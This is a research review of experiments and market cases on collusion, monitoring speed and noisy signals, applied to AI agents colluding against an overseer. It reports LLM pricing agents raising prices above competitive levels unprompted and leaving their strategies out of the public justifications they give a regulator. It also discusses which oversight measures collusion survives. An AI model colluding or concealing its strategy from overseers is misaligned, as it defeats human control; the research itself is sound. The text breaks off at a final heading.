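Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, had pairs of students play prisoner's dilemmas that lasted 60 seconds. Some students could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment and saw their partner's switches immediately. Others played eight rounds in the 60 seconds and saw their partner's choice only at the end of each round. For the rest, a single choice counted for the whole minute. Each student played 32 games, with a new random partner each time.

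The researchers used four sets of payoffs. The table converts them to the scale of the silence-or-report game, in which mutual cooperation earns 2 and mutual defection earns 0. The last three columns give the median share of the minute in which both players cooperated, after 12 games of practice.

| Payoff for defecting on a cooperator | Payoff for that cooperator | Free switching | Eight rounds | One choice |
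|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | −1.3 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 4.7 | −1.3 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 6 | −8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | −8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |

Across all four, the medians were 89, 25 and 0 percent. The payoffs mattered a lot with eight rounds and little with free switching.

When players could switch freely, the first to defect almost always gained less than a cent, because their partner typically responded in 0.62 seconds. Offering to cooperate also risked little money, since a player could quickly withdraw the offer if their partner didn't follow. Most pairs that didn't start out cooperating were cooperating within about three seconds, and they usually continued until the last few seconds of the game.

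This is puzzling because everyone knew when the game would end, so by backward reasoning both players should have defected throughout. Friedman and Oprea's explanation is that people will accept a very small loss. Suppose a player in the silence-or-report game stays silent until its partner reports, however late that is. Compared with reporting at the best possible moment, it loses at most

((3 − 2) + (0 − (−1))) × τ = 2τ,

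where τ is the reaction lag as a share of the whole game. The first term is the gain it missed by not reporting first, and the second is the cost of being caught out. With a lag of 1 percent of the game, the loss is at most 0.02, out of the 2 that silence earns over the whole game. With eight rounds it can reach 0.25. Giving up on silence much too early costs more than either.

From this reasoning Friedman and Oprea derived a formula that predicts cooperation will fall linearly as the lag grows. With the silence-or-report payoffs, it predicts cooperation for 97 percent of the game at a lag of 1 percent, 65 percent at a lag of one-eighth, and none at lags above about a third. They tested the formula in new sessions, using the payoffs in the second row of the table and dividing the minute into 2, 4, 8, 15, 30 or 60 rounds. Cooperation never took hold with 2 or 4 rounds, and it approached the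 free-switching level with 60. The medians were close to the predictions, although the formula assumes simple strategies and the same approach allows other equilibria.

Shorter rounds let players both see a defection and respond to it sooner, so the experiment does not separate the effect of faster monitoring from that of faster reaction. The free-switching sessions also had only 38 participants.

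### Known and unknown end dates

In *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015) studied how a fixed or random end time affects cooperation. Each of the 240 participants played 23 games, always with a new partner, and could switch actions about six times a second. Some games lasted exactly 20 or 60 seconds, while others ended at random, after 20 or 60 seconds on average.

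In the 60-second games, median cooperation was about 84 percent whether or not players knew when the game would end. In the 20-second games, it was 79 percent with a known end and 47 percent with a random one. By contrast, in earlier experiments with separate rounds, people usually cooperated less when they knew which round was the last.

With experience, players in these games also learned to defect later, whereas people in games with separate rounds learn to defect earlier. In the 60-second games with a known end, cooperation broke down for good an average of 18 seconds before the end in the first six games, but only 7 seconds before it in the last five. An overseer therefore could not rely on announcing when a project would finish to break up a pact between agents that react quickly.

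Random endings reduced cooperation in the short games, which Bigoni and colleagues attribute to learning. Some of the random games ended almost at once, and in those games defection earned more. People who had played several of them took longer to discover that cooperation earned more on average. Weak incentives don't seem to explain the reduction. For players who take one second to react, cooperation can be an equilibrium if the game lasts two seconds on average, and these games lasted ten times as long.

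To check this, the researchers ran games with the same varied lengths as the short random ones but told players each length in advance. Average cooperation rose from 52 to 57 percent, still below the 63 percent seen when every game lasted 20 seconds. Both the variation in length and the uncertainty about it seem to have slowed learning, and uncertainty had the larger effect. Random interventions by an overseer might likewise discourage inexperienced agents from colluding even where the incentives permit it, but the effect could fade as the agents gained experience.

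Fast reactions are less effective at sustaining cooperation in larger groups. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, ran continuous games with groups of two to nine, and chose the payoffs so that the discount factor needed for cooperation was the same at every size. Cooperation still fell as groups grew. They attribute the fall to greater uncertainty about what the other players would do, which is again a problem of equilibrium selection. Cooperation also dropped sharply when players could choose any level between full cooperation and full defection.

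### Noisier signals

The players in the experiments above saw one another's choices exactly. *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* (Aoyagi and Fréchette, 2009) varied the quality of monitoring and kept speed constant. In it, 240 students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 90 percent chance of another round. After each round, both players saw the same number, which included random noise and averaged 20 if both had cooperated and 18 if one had defected.

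The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation players obtained after the first few games. Zero is what players would get if both always defected, and 100 percent is what they would get if both always cooperated.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Best symmetric equilibrium | What players obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 85% |
| 1.4 | 95% | 77% |
| 5.7 | 49% | 70% |
| 14.1 | 0% | 47% |
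| No signal at all | 0% | 27% |

As predicted, cooperation fell as noise increased. Players first cooperated at similar levels in every condition, but with practice they cooperated more where an equilibrium could support cooperation and less where none could. They did worse than the best equilibrium when the signal was clear and better when it was noisy.

Some of the cooperation had nothing to do with the threat of punishment. In a further condition, players met a new partner every round and still obtained 42 percent of the possible gain. The payoffs encouraged this, because a player who trusted a partner who defected earned 15 instead of 16. In the silence-or-report game, a player loses half as much from misplaced trust as they earn from mutual silence.

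Players also used simpler strategies than grim trigger. At most noise levels, the best-fitting strategy was to cooperate if the latest number was above some cutoff and defect otherwise, ignoring earlier numbers. A player following this rule cooperates again after the next number above the cutoff, so a false alarm does less damage than under grim trigger.

*The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) reports a later experiment that included private monitoring, and people sustained cooperation there too. They were more lenient when monitoring was noisy, whether public or private, than when it was exact, which offset some of the harm that noise does to cooperation.

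### Speed under noisy monitoring

*Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, 2012) tested whether speed can hurt collusion, as Sannikov and Skrzypacz had shown in theory. In the experiment, 96 students each ran a firm in a two-firm market. Each firm produced either 3 or 4 units, and the price was 12 minus total output, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.3. Players saw the price but not the other firm's output. The average profits matched those in the silence-or-report table, except that a player who defected on a cooperator earned 4 instead of 3.

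The reaction lag was one, two or three periods, during which a firm could not change its output. After each lag, the market continued with a probability of 90, 82 or 74 percent, respectively, so it lasted 10 to 12 periods on average whatever the lag. Each student played seven matches, each with a different partner.

With exact monitoring, an equilibrium could have supported collusion at all three lags. With noisy prices, it could do so only at a lag of two, because the single price seen at a lag of one was too little evidence, and a lag of three let a cheater profit for too long.

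Average cooperation was 24.7 percent at a lag of one, 25.4 percent at two and 20.5 percent at three, and none of the differences was statistically significant. A pattern resembling the prediction appeared as players gained experience. Cooperation declined over the seven matches at lags of one and three but not at two. In the last two matches it was highest at a lag of two, but only the difference from a lag of three was significant.

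That pattern did not hold in a larger sample. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2019), in *Frequency of Interaction, Communication and Collusion*, reported results for 144 participants under the same rules. Cooperation averaged 27.7, 24.1 and 22.9 percent at the three lags, and with experience it settled at a low level at all of them.

This is weak evidence against the theory, because mutual defection is also an equilibrium at a lag of two. The three conditions also gave players almost the same incentives. Under the paper's equations, the strongest threat players could make was worth about 97 percent of the gain from cheating at a lag of one, 102 percent at two and 94 percent at three. A player would have had to be very precise to treat these differently. Bigoni and colleagues themselves suggest that the incentives may not have varied enough to produce strong effects.

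To test whether players were failing to coordinate, the researchers let another 144 participants chat for two minutes before each match. Cooperation rose to 70, 74 and 66 percent. The lag of two now did better on some measures. Unbroken cooperation at the start of a match lasted 5.9 periods on average at that lag, compared with about 3 at the others. But matches at a lag of two happened to run longer, which accounts for part of the gap. After adjusting for match length, overall cooperation was still 11 to 13 percentage points higher at a lag of two, but the advantage in unbroken cooperation over a lag of one was no longer statistically significant.

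Talking affected cooperation much more than speed did, and raised it even at lags where no equilibrium supports it. The chats suggest that talking helped players agree to be patient about low prices. They discussed this in 19 percent of chats at a lag of one, where false alarms were the main threat, compared with 10 percent at two and 5 percent at three. One player wrote, "if you get a loss its the shock not me". At lags of one and two, pairs that discussed patience cooperated for longer, although they may have been more cooperative to begin with.

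In theory, promises to ignore a low price should fail, because they make it safer to cheat the partner who made them. The students often kept cooperating anyway. If AI agents behaved similarly, an overseer who relied on noise and fast reactions to prevent collusion could lose much of that protection by letting the agents talk before they start work.

### From people to AI agents

The experiments support the basic mechanism under exact monitoring, since people cooperated more when a defector had less time to profit. But the speed of AI agents may add less than it seems to. Friedman and Oprea's formula depends on the lag as a share of the interaction, and for people in a one-minute game that share was already down to 1 percent. With the silence-or-report payoffs, cutting it to zero would raise predicted cooperation only from 97 to 100 percent. Machine speed would matter more in interactions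 that last a second or two, which are too short for people to respond. An LLM agent waiting several minutes for a tool to finish could respond more slowly than the students did.

People also had little time to learn. They played between 4 and 36 games, while a developer can train an AI agent on many thousands of episodes. Since practice tended to widen the differences between conditions in Aoyagi and Fréchette's experiment, the students' results may understate how strongly monitoring would affect well-trained agents. An agent that faces an unfamiliar situation and remembers no earlier projects would be more like a beginner.

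Differences in attention between people and AI agents could make collusion easier or harder for the agents. Friedman and Oprea thought that some brief defections were mistakes or relief from boredom, which software might avoid. Software can also keep track of every past signal. However, Sannikov and Skrzypacz's argument that speed prevents collusion depends on players exploiting each new piece of information, and people seem to do this only roughly. Agents that calculated more carefully might find it harder than the students did to maintain a pact when signals are noisy.

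Finally, people brought social norms into the experiments. They cooperated with partners they would not meet again, and in the chats they made promises that nobody could enforce. Language models may have learned similar habits from human writing, but their developers also train them to follow instructions. None of these experiments had an overseer, so no participant had to choose between loyalty to a partner and a duty to someone else.

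One direct comparison suggests that experiments with people can understate how much machines collude. Werner (2025) put people and self-learning pricing algorithms in the same simulated market and found that markets could become more collusive when algorithms set the prices. In markets with three firms, this happened when most firms used an algorithm and the human sellers were inexperienced. The algorithms learned by trial and error in one narrow task, so they are also an imperfect guide to LLM agents.

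## Markets where prices became visible or pricing became fast

Firms that fix prices have been evading competition authorities for more than a century, so cartels are the longest-observed case of coordination against an overseer. A firm cheats on a cartel by undercutting the agreed price. Unlike an agent that reports its partner, the firm tells the authority nothing, and it gains from customers who switch to it. The incentives are otherwise similar, since the firm profits until its rivals notice and respond. In several markets, governments or new software have changed how quickly rivals can do this.

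### Published prices for Danish concrete

Danish concrete producers used to post list prices and then give individual customers large, confidential discounts. Wet concrete keeps for only about two hours, so a typical buyer could choose among fewer than five plants. The Danish Competition Council hoped buyers would shop around more if they knew what each plant really charged. In October 1993, it decided to collect invoice prices from 18 plants and publish each plant's figures about once a quarter.

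*Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) reports that prices for the two published grades of concrete rose by 19 percent between January and October 1994, while consumer prices rose by about 2 percent. Around Aarhus, Denmark's second-largest city, the increase coincided with the Council's releases. The Council published the January figures on 8 April and the April figures on 5 July, and prices rose by 20 to 25 percent between April and July. Prices at the four main plants there initially differed from their average by up to 30 percent, but by the end they differed by only 2 to 4 percent and the biggest discounts had disappeared.

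Albaek and colleagues could not get earlier prices or prices from other regions, so they had no comparison group and checked other explanations for the price increase instead. Construction was recovering from a recession, but concrete output was still below its 1991 level, and the industry had plenty of spare capacity. Wages hardly moved, and cement became cheaper. Prices also rose most around Aarhus, where the published figures covered nearly all the local competitors. They rose less in Copenhagen, where the Council had sampled only half the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where the sampled plants were far apart.

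The Council already had the invoices, so publishing the prices did not improve its oversight. Publication let the producers monitor each other better than they could easily have done on their own. Their trade association could have asked members for prices, but a member that gave secret discounts would have had a reason to lie. The Council stopped publishing the prices in December 1996.

### Online petrol prices in Chile

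Published prices also reach customers, and their effect depends on whether customers use them. In 2012, Chile required petrol stations to post their prices on a government website and update them within 15 minutes of any change. The website launched in the Santiago region in March and expanded to the rest of the country in stages until July. *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* (Luco, 2018) used this staggered launch to compare stations already on the website with stations in regions not yet covered.

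Margins rose by about 9 percent on average, and by similar amounts at all the major brands. Leaving out any one of the six cities in the data gives estimates between 8 and 11 percent. The comparison covers a short period, because every region was in the system after five months, but the estimate barely changes if the data stop in August 2012.

The change in margins varied widely by area, from a rise of about 12 percent in the poorest areas to a fall of about 4 percent in the richest. Margins were lower where people most often used a smartphone app to look up petrol prices, and once Luco accounted for these searches, income no longer had a statistically significant effect. This is only a correlation, and some of the searches may have come from station managers checking rivals' prices.

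Luco explains the pattern with a model in which publication has two opposing effects. It shortens the time before rivals notice that a station has undercut them. But it also tells more customers about the low price, so undercutting pays more while it lasts. The silence-or-report game has the same trade-off. If a reporter earned *T* instead of 3, silence would require

δ ≥ (*T* − 2)/*T*.

Doubling *T*, the payoff from breaking the pact, from 3 to 6 raises the minimum discount factor that sustains the pact from 1/3 to 2/3, so the agents would have to respond to a breach about 2.7 times as fast to keep it. A public log could therefore weaken collusion among AI agents if someone outside the pact reads it and rewards whichever agent breaks the pact.

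Price disclosure has helped customers elsewhere. Luco cites research finding that signs showing nearby stations' prices cut margins on Italian motorways by 20 percent, and that online disclosure lowered Israeli supermarket prices after several months. Coordination can also be slow to appear. Petrol stations in Perth, Australia, took 12 years to learn to coordinate through a system that required them to tell the authorities their next day's prices.

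### How the lysine cartel checked its members

Most cartels have to organize their own monitoring. The producers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, first agreed on a target price. The agreement failed because each producer could secretly undercut it, and the others could not tell from a fall in the market price who was responsible. The cartel then began to collect each producer's sales figures every month. The members could now see when a producer sold more than its share, and the collusion held. According to the US Department of Justice, the cartel could set the price in every country to the penny, effective the next day.

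The monthly figures may not explain all of the cartel's success, because the producers also agreed on how much each would sell. The European Commission's case against them covered these agreements and the exchange of sales data. But other cartels used similar methods. *How Do Cartels Operate?* (Harrington, 2006) reviewed about 20 Commission decisions and found that cartels monitored prices but paid more attention to sales. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz) derives conditions under which firms report their sales truthfully and compensate one another, as the citric acid cartel did, even though their prices and sales are private.

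The authorities caught all of these cartels. A cartel that managed without sales reports would leave fewer documents and might be harder to find. In the lysine case, the reports became evidence when investigators obtained "score sheets" from one producer that listed sales targets and actual monthly sales. The FBI had also recorded the cartel's meetings with the help of a cooperating witness, whom the sales reports could not expose because they showed only whether a member sold too much.

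### Pricing software at German petrol stations

German petrol stations have had to report their prices almost in real time since 2013, so they could already see one another's prices when pricing software became widely available in 2017. The software let them respond faster and learn from the results.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened to margins. Stations do not usually disclose whether they use such software, so the researchers had to infer it. Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, describe the method in a shorter article, also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. For each station, the team looked for abrupt changes in four things:

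- how many times a day it changed its price
- how quickly it responded to competitors' price changes
- how it responded to changes in the price of crude oil
- how it responded to local weather

The team counted a station as having adopted the software if the sharpest changes in at least two of these came within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

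Stations that adopt software may differ from other stations in ways that also affect their margins. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because they reasoned that headquarters often encourages stations to adopt or helps them pay. Using this method, they estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15 percent.

Stations without local competitors gained nothing from adopting. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station had adopted, and then by almost 40 percent relative to markets where none had. After adopting, stations in these markets were more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately but no more likely to follow a price rise.

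One would expect this pattern if stations were deterring one another from undercutting. A firm is more tempted to undercut when its rivals respond slowly, regardless of its own speed. Likewise, the two agents that could sustain silence only by responding within about 11 hours must both be that fast. If one responded in a minute and the other in a day, the slow agent would gain almost nothing by reporting, because its partner would respond so quickly. But the fast agent could profit for a whole day, so it would report and the pact would fail.

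The evidence is still indirect. Two of the four signs of adoption concern speed, so a station that sped up its pricing for some other reason could have been counted as an adopter. The data also don't show whether competing stations used the same software. If they did, a common supplier might have been able to coordinate their prices. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies involved.

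People may also limit what the software does. In the experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants chose whether to use a pricing algorithm and whether to keep control over its decisions. These choices could greatly reduce the algorithms' effect on prices and sometimes reversed it. However, software developers told researchers studying the German market, through promotional material, that most customers let the algorithms run without intervention.

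### Faster pricing without collusion

Speed can raise prices even when nobody colludes. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) documents that some online retailers can change prices more often than others and respond automatically to rivals. In the paper's model, such algorithms can raise prices in a competitive equilibrium, where firms respond to current prices but do not punish past behaviour.

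In an invented example, two shops have no costs, and each sells 12 minus twice its own price plus the other shop's price, in units. One sets its price once a week, and the other can respond within seconds.

| | Slow shop's price | Fast shop's price | Slow shop's profit | Fast shop's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at the same time | 4.00 | 4.00 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| Fast shop responds to slow shop | 4.29 | 4.07 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
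| Full collusion | 6.00 | 6.00 | 36.0 | 36.0 |

Whenever the slow shop raises its price by 1, the fast shop earns the most by raising its own by 0.25. The slow shop anticipates this response, so it knows that a price increase will lose it fewer customers than if the fast shop kept its price fixed. Both shops end up with higher prices and profits, without any threat or agreement.

The effect can be much larger if the fast firm can also commit to a rule for responding. In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025), such a firm raises prices substantially even though its rival cares only about short-run profits and cannot collude.

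Something similar could happen in the silence-or-report game. Suppose one agent chooses once a day and cares only about that day (δ = 0), while its partner runs a program that copies its choice within a second. Silence earns the slow agent 2 and reporting earns it almost nothing, so it stays silent. The fast agent could also commit to reporting its silent partner up to two-thirds of the time, because silence would still earn the slow agent about as much as reporting. Without a commitment, the fast agent would report all the time.

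The German results fit mutual deterrence better than one-sided speed, because margins did not rise where only some stations had adopted. But commitment seems to have mattered in another petrol market. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, found that competition weakened when one retailer lost access to detailed, frequently updated data on its rivals' prices after an antitrust settlement. They argue that the retailer's ignorance committed it to its prices, which raised margins. Hiding information from one member of a group can therefore weaken competition within the group.

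### A rule that slowed only price rises

In April 2026, Germany limited petrol stations to one price increase a day, at noon, but let them cut prices at any time. Stations had been changing prices more than 20 times a day.

*Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) compared margins at about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after the change. Petrol margins rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre, though the effect weakened over time, and diesel margins did not change significantly. The rule applied everywhere at once, so there was no comparison group, and the Iran war was disrupting fuel markets. *Bayesian Causal Estimation of Germany's Recent Fuel Price Policy* used a different statistical method and also found that petrol prices rose by nearly 5 cents and diesel prices did not change. By September, the lower prices that the rule's supporters had hoped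 for had not appeared, and the upper house of parliament was considering whether to abolish it, according to ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026).

Stations could still punish a rival under the rule, since they do that by cutting prices. The rule may even have made undercutting less attractive, because a station that cuts its price cannot raise it again until noon, while its rivals can match the cut at once. Jung and colleagues mention that more predictable prices might make tacit coordination easier, although predictability also helps customers choose when to buy. An overseer that limits how often AI agents can act would need to check that the limit slows retaliation.

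### Tacit coordination and the law on pricing software

The studies of concrete and petrol infer coordination from prices and margins, without observing any agreement. Firms can reach high prices just by watching and responding to one another, which economists call tacit collusion. Clark and Ershov explain that competition authorities look for explicit communication because collusion is hard to prove from high prices alone. In most countries, a firm that adopts pricing software on its own therefore breaks no competition law, even if its competitors do the same and prices rise.

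Software that competitors share is easier to challenge, because it may carry information between them. The best-known American cases concern RealPage, whose software landlords use to set rents. Renters accused the company and about 50 large apartment owners and operators of colluding to raise rents. In October 2026, a federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settlements do not establish whether the landlords colluded.

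RealPage also agreed to settle with the Department of Justice. The proposed terms would limit how its software uses competing landlords' nonpublic data, according to Albertson, Ensign and colleagues in *DOJ's RealPage Settlement*. The terms would restrict what the landlords' shared intermediary can learn and pass on, but would not ban pricing software. RealPage argues that the settlement makes a group of states' antitrust claims moot, but the states disagree, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

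Courts have not settled on a single approach to algorithmic pricing. Arnold & Porter's *Algorithmic Pricing Bans Go Coast to Coast* (2025) describes some cases that judges dismissed, others in which they would weigh the software's harms against its benefits, and others in which they treated an agreement to share confidential data through an algorithm as illegal in itself.

Some states have passed their own laws. Since January 2026, California has prohibited the use of a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. Morrison Foerster's *(Still) All About Algorithms* describes the definition as broad, covering any method used by two or more people that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. New York's law on rents goes further. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it treats a landlord's use of an algorithm's recommendations to set rental terms as an unlawful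 agreement. Another law firm, Patterson Belknap, reports that RealPage has challenged the New York law as a violation of free speech.

Clark and Ershov propose that authorities also test pricing algorithms in simulated markets before firms use them, and flag any that punish price cuts to keep prices high. Competition authorities mostly have to investigate firms from outside, after the fact, but the overseer of an AI agent can often run the agent in a simulation, inspect its records and stop it. Collusion that survives in a market might therefore not survive under this kind of oversight. The market evidence is a better guide to what makes collusion profitable than to how long AI agents could keep it hidden.

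## Experiments with AI agents

Researchers can put AI agents in an artificial market or workplace and change one condition at a time. Most have tested whether agents collude at all. A few have changed what agents can see of one another, but none of the experiments with language models described here changed how quickly agents can react. Collusion is weaker evidence of danger when agents are told to collude than when they do so unasked.

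### Learning algorithms and their memory

The early experiments used simple learning algorithms. Calvano and colleagues (2020) had Q-learning algorithms set prices against each other in a simulated market. A Q-learning algorithm estimates how much each action will earn, usually picks the one with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another. Nobody told the algorithms to collude, yet they learned to charge more than the competitive price. Compte (2023) explains in *Q-learning with biased policy rules* that once the algorithms stop experimenting, collusion survives only if they have memory, so that each one's price can depend on what the other charged before.

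Noise seems to be a weak safeguard against these algorithms. According to *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026), earlier researchers found that imperfect monitoring weakened collusion only modestly. Compte simulated algorithms without memory and found that they could get stuck in long spells of mutual defection. To escape, both had to try cooperating at about the same time, which happened less often when random shocks affected their payoffs separately. But each player could gain by giving its algorithm a built-in preference for cooperation, and cooperation was then about equally high with and without noise. Noise that stops basic algorithms from colluding may therefore fail to stop those that developers have tuned for profit.

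Two results concern timing, although neither compares fast and slow agents in the same market. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) reviews a finding by Klein (2021) that when Q-learning algorithms take turns setting prices, they can learn cycles in which they undercut each other step by step and then raise prices again. Compte describes a theoretical result by Banchio and Mantegazza that if feedback is instant, algorithms that start out defecting keep defecting, because they never experiment at the same moment. Compte adds that this could change if an experiment had to last for some time before it gave reliable feedback.

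*Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) found in a randomized experiment that agents learned to charge more when they kept the same partner than when they moved among several. This fits the earlier point that a reporter escapes punishment if the overseer gives it a new partner.

### Why longer recall can favour collusion

*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, October 2026) proves a theorem about which equilibrium players reach, a question the folk theorem leaves open. In the paper's model, each player holds a belief about how the others behave and chooses a nearly optimal response to it. The players keep their strategies fixed for a long stretch of play, called an epoch, then test their beliefs against what they observed and replace any that fail. A player may also replace a belief that passed, but it does so less often the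 more it expects to earn.

The player with the lowest payoff is therefore the most likely to upset the current arrangement. In the silence-or-report game, under one possible setting of the learning rule, an agent that averages 2 a round abandons a good belief in one epoch out of 10,000. An agent that averages 1 does so in one out of 1,000, and an agent that averages 0 in one out of 100. Mutual silence is the most durable of the three arrangements, ahead of taking turns and mutual reporting. Wang and Wu prove that as players abandon good beliefs less often and make fewer testing errors, they spend nearly all their time in the approximate equilibria where the worst-off player does best.

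Recall determines which equilibria are available. If players can respond only to the last *L* public signals, any equilibrium at that length still exists when they remember *L* + 1, since they can ignore the oldest signal. Longer recall can also add equilibria. For example, the four-round punishments that suited the two agents under noisy monitoring require them to remember an alarm for at least four rounds. Because the learning process picks the equilibrium with the highest minimum payoff, longer recall can raise that payoff, as the players themselves estimate it, but cannot lower it.

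Wang and Wu show that learning can make collusion inevitable among firms that choose how much to produce. If the firms are patient enough, remember enough and observe one another accurately enough, then under some learning settings every long-run outcome gives each firm more profit than the least profitable firm earns under competition. When the firms are identical, their profits can come close to the monopoly level.

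The result suggests that an overseer could make collusion less likely by limiting agents' memory of earlier rounds. But the result depends on a learning rule that requires players to know the structure of the game, update in coordinated epochs and restart the game many times to collect data. Developers don't train LLM agents this way, and the paper includes no tests of the prediction on them.

### Language models that set prices

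Unlike Q-learning algorithms, language models can set prices in a market without long training in it first. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer asked whether language models would collude without instructions to do so. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes their work as the first experimental study of this question. The models reached prices above the competitive level, and each agent's price followed its rival's previous price in a way that looked like reward and punishment. Rewording the instructions changed how high prices went but did not eliminate the effect.

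Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied what the agents could see. They used a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters and told each agent to maximize its profits and to use a discount factor of 0.95 if it was patient or 0 if it was short-sighted. Each agent saw its own prices, sales and profits for up to 100 past rounds, and usually its rivals' prices too. Nobody told the agents to collude or gave them a way to talk. The researchers ran each condition 10 times, for up to 1,000 rounds each time.

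| Agents in the market | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents that see each other's prices | 22% |
| Two patient agents, one of which cannot see its rival's prices | 7% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The second row is the most direct test of monitoring among these experiments. Preventing one agent from seeing its rival removed about two-thirds of the price increase. Keppo and colleagues had predicted a fall, using a condition that matches the one for missed reports in the silence-or-report game. The remaining 7 percent increase may reflect what the agent could infer from its own sales, which fell whenever its rival cut prices.

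An overseer can't assume that hiding information from one agent will reduce collusion, because it had the opposite effect in the petrol market that Byrne and colleagues studied.

Pairing different agents had mixed effects on prices. When a language model faced a Q-learning algorithm, prices stayed near the competitive level and the two never settled on a common price. But when the 32-billion-parameter model faced one with 14 billion parameters, prices still rose by 21 percent, with the smaller model following the larger one's lead. Using models of different sizes from one family may therefore do little to prevent collusion.

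The agents often mentioned price wars in their written reasoning, and one wrote that its price would help by "avoiding a potential price war". Keppo and colleagues warn that such remarks don't establish how the model reached its decision, so they rely on the prices. They found the same general pattern with GPT-5 mini, which also responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. Ten runs per condition are enough to detect differences this large, but the main results come from one fairly small model.

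### Pricing agents that know a regulator is involved

*Oversight is Not Compliance* (Anto and Vazquez, ICML 2026) varied oversight, whereas the previous experiment varied monitoring. Pairs of agents set prices under an antitrust rule, and a simulated regulator either only logged what they did, asked an agent once to revise its price, or vetoed the price.

No intervention worked best for all three models. Vetoes brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices to the competitive level. DeepSeek-Chat V3 responded most to requests for revision, which pushed its prices below the competitive level. GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices above that level under every intervention. In its notes, GPT-5.4 mini treated the regulator's cap as a hard limit, and it set prices just below the cap, while DeepSeek aimed to cut its prices further than the cap required. Claude described the limit in its notes as something it had discovered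 about the market.

Anto and Vazquez also compared three places where an agent's strategy might show: its private notes, its public justification for the price, and a structured form on which it disclosed what it was doing. Sometimes the public justification left out a strategy that appeared in the notes, and in other cases the notes did not reveal the strategy either. The form was the clearest of the three, but none was reliable.

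The agents again had no instruction to collude, so the study suggests that oversight can change prices without the overseer learning why. An overseer who tested only one model could choose the wrong intervention for another. The regulator did not change what the agents could see of each other or how fast they moved, so the results don't show whether changing either would have made the rule easier to enforce.

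### Programs written by language models

In theory, agents that can read each other's code can cooperate in a single round. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could take part in such games. They first gave 12 models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 84 percent of the time even after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models did worse on programs that made random choices. That could be a problem for pacts based on simulation, because the programs used in them sometimes cooperate at random.

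The researchers then had pairs of agents, all based on the open-weight model Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other. Each program received its opponent's code as input and played ten rounds. The agents then saw the results and the opponent's program and wrote new programs. This cycle ran ten times, and the researchers repeated the whole series ten times for each pairing. Subtracting 1 from every payoff in their prisoner's dilemma gives the silence-or-report table, except that a player who defects on a cooperator gets 4 instead of 3.

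Some agents were told only to maximize their payoff. Others were also told to avoid deception, and a third group was told to use deception where it helped. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents soon abandoned complicated programs and settled on variants of tit for tat. Their programs read the opponent's code most in the first cycle. Afterwards they read it much less and relied on the opponent's past moves instead.

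Exploitation came mainly from agents adapting to the program they had just seen. After the first cycle, about 90 percent of new programs reacted to the opponent's previous one. Agents told to deceive most often tried to exploit a weakness in that program, and they were the main users of code designed to mislead a reader. Agents that had to avoid deception mostly added defences and sometimes copied their opponent's ideas. The other two groups made only moderate gains at the expense of these agents, and the agents told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents overall.

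Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner mainly report payoffs rather than how often the programs cooperated. They also used the payoffs to simulate a population in which successful types of agent spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of non-deceptive agents and a population of deceptive ones were both stable. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's, agents that simply maximized their payoff took over. Making the code readable therefore did not solve the problem of equilibrium selection in these games.

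It is also unclear how much the readable code contributed to cooperation, because every pair could read each other's code and the experiment had no comparison with hidden code. The programs also played repeated rounds, so they could punish defection in later rounds. This may be why they read less code as time went on. A one-round game would better test whether language models can build the kind of pact that program equilibrium makes possible.

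Earlier attempts were discouraging. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite a 2020 study in which transparent agents trained by reinforcement learning did not settle on cooperation. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament between human-written programs, reading an opponent's code was so error-prone that the top finishers ignored it. In that paper's own game, players instead write their strategies in prose and language models interpret them, which is closer to how people give instructions to LLM agents.

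### A private channel inside a team

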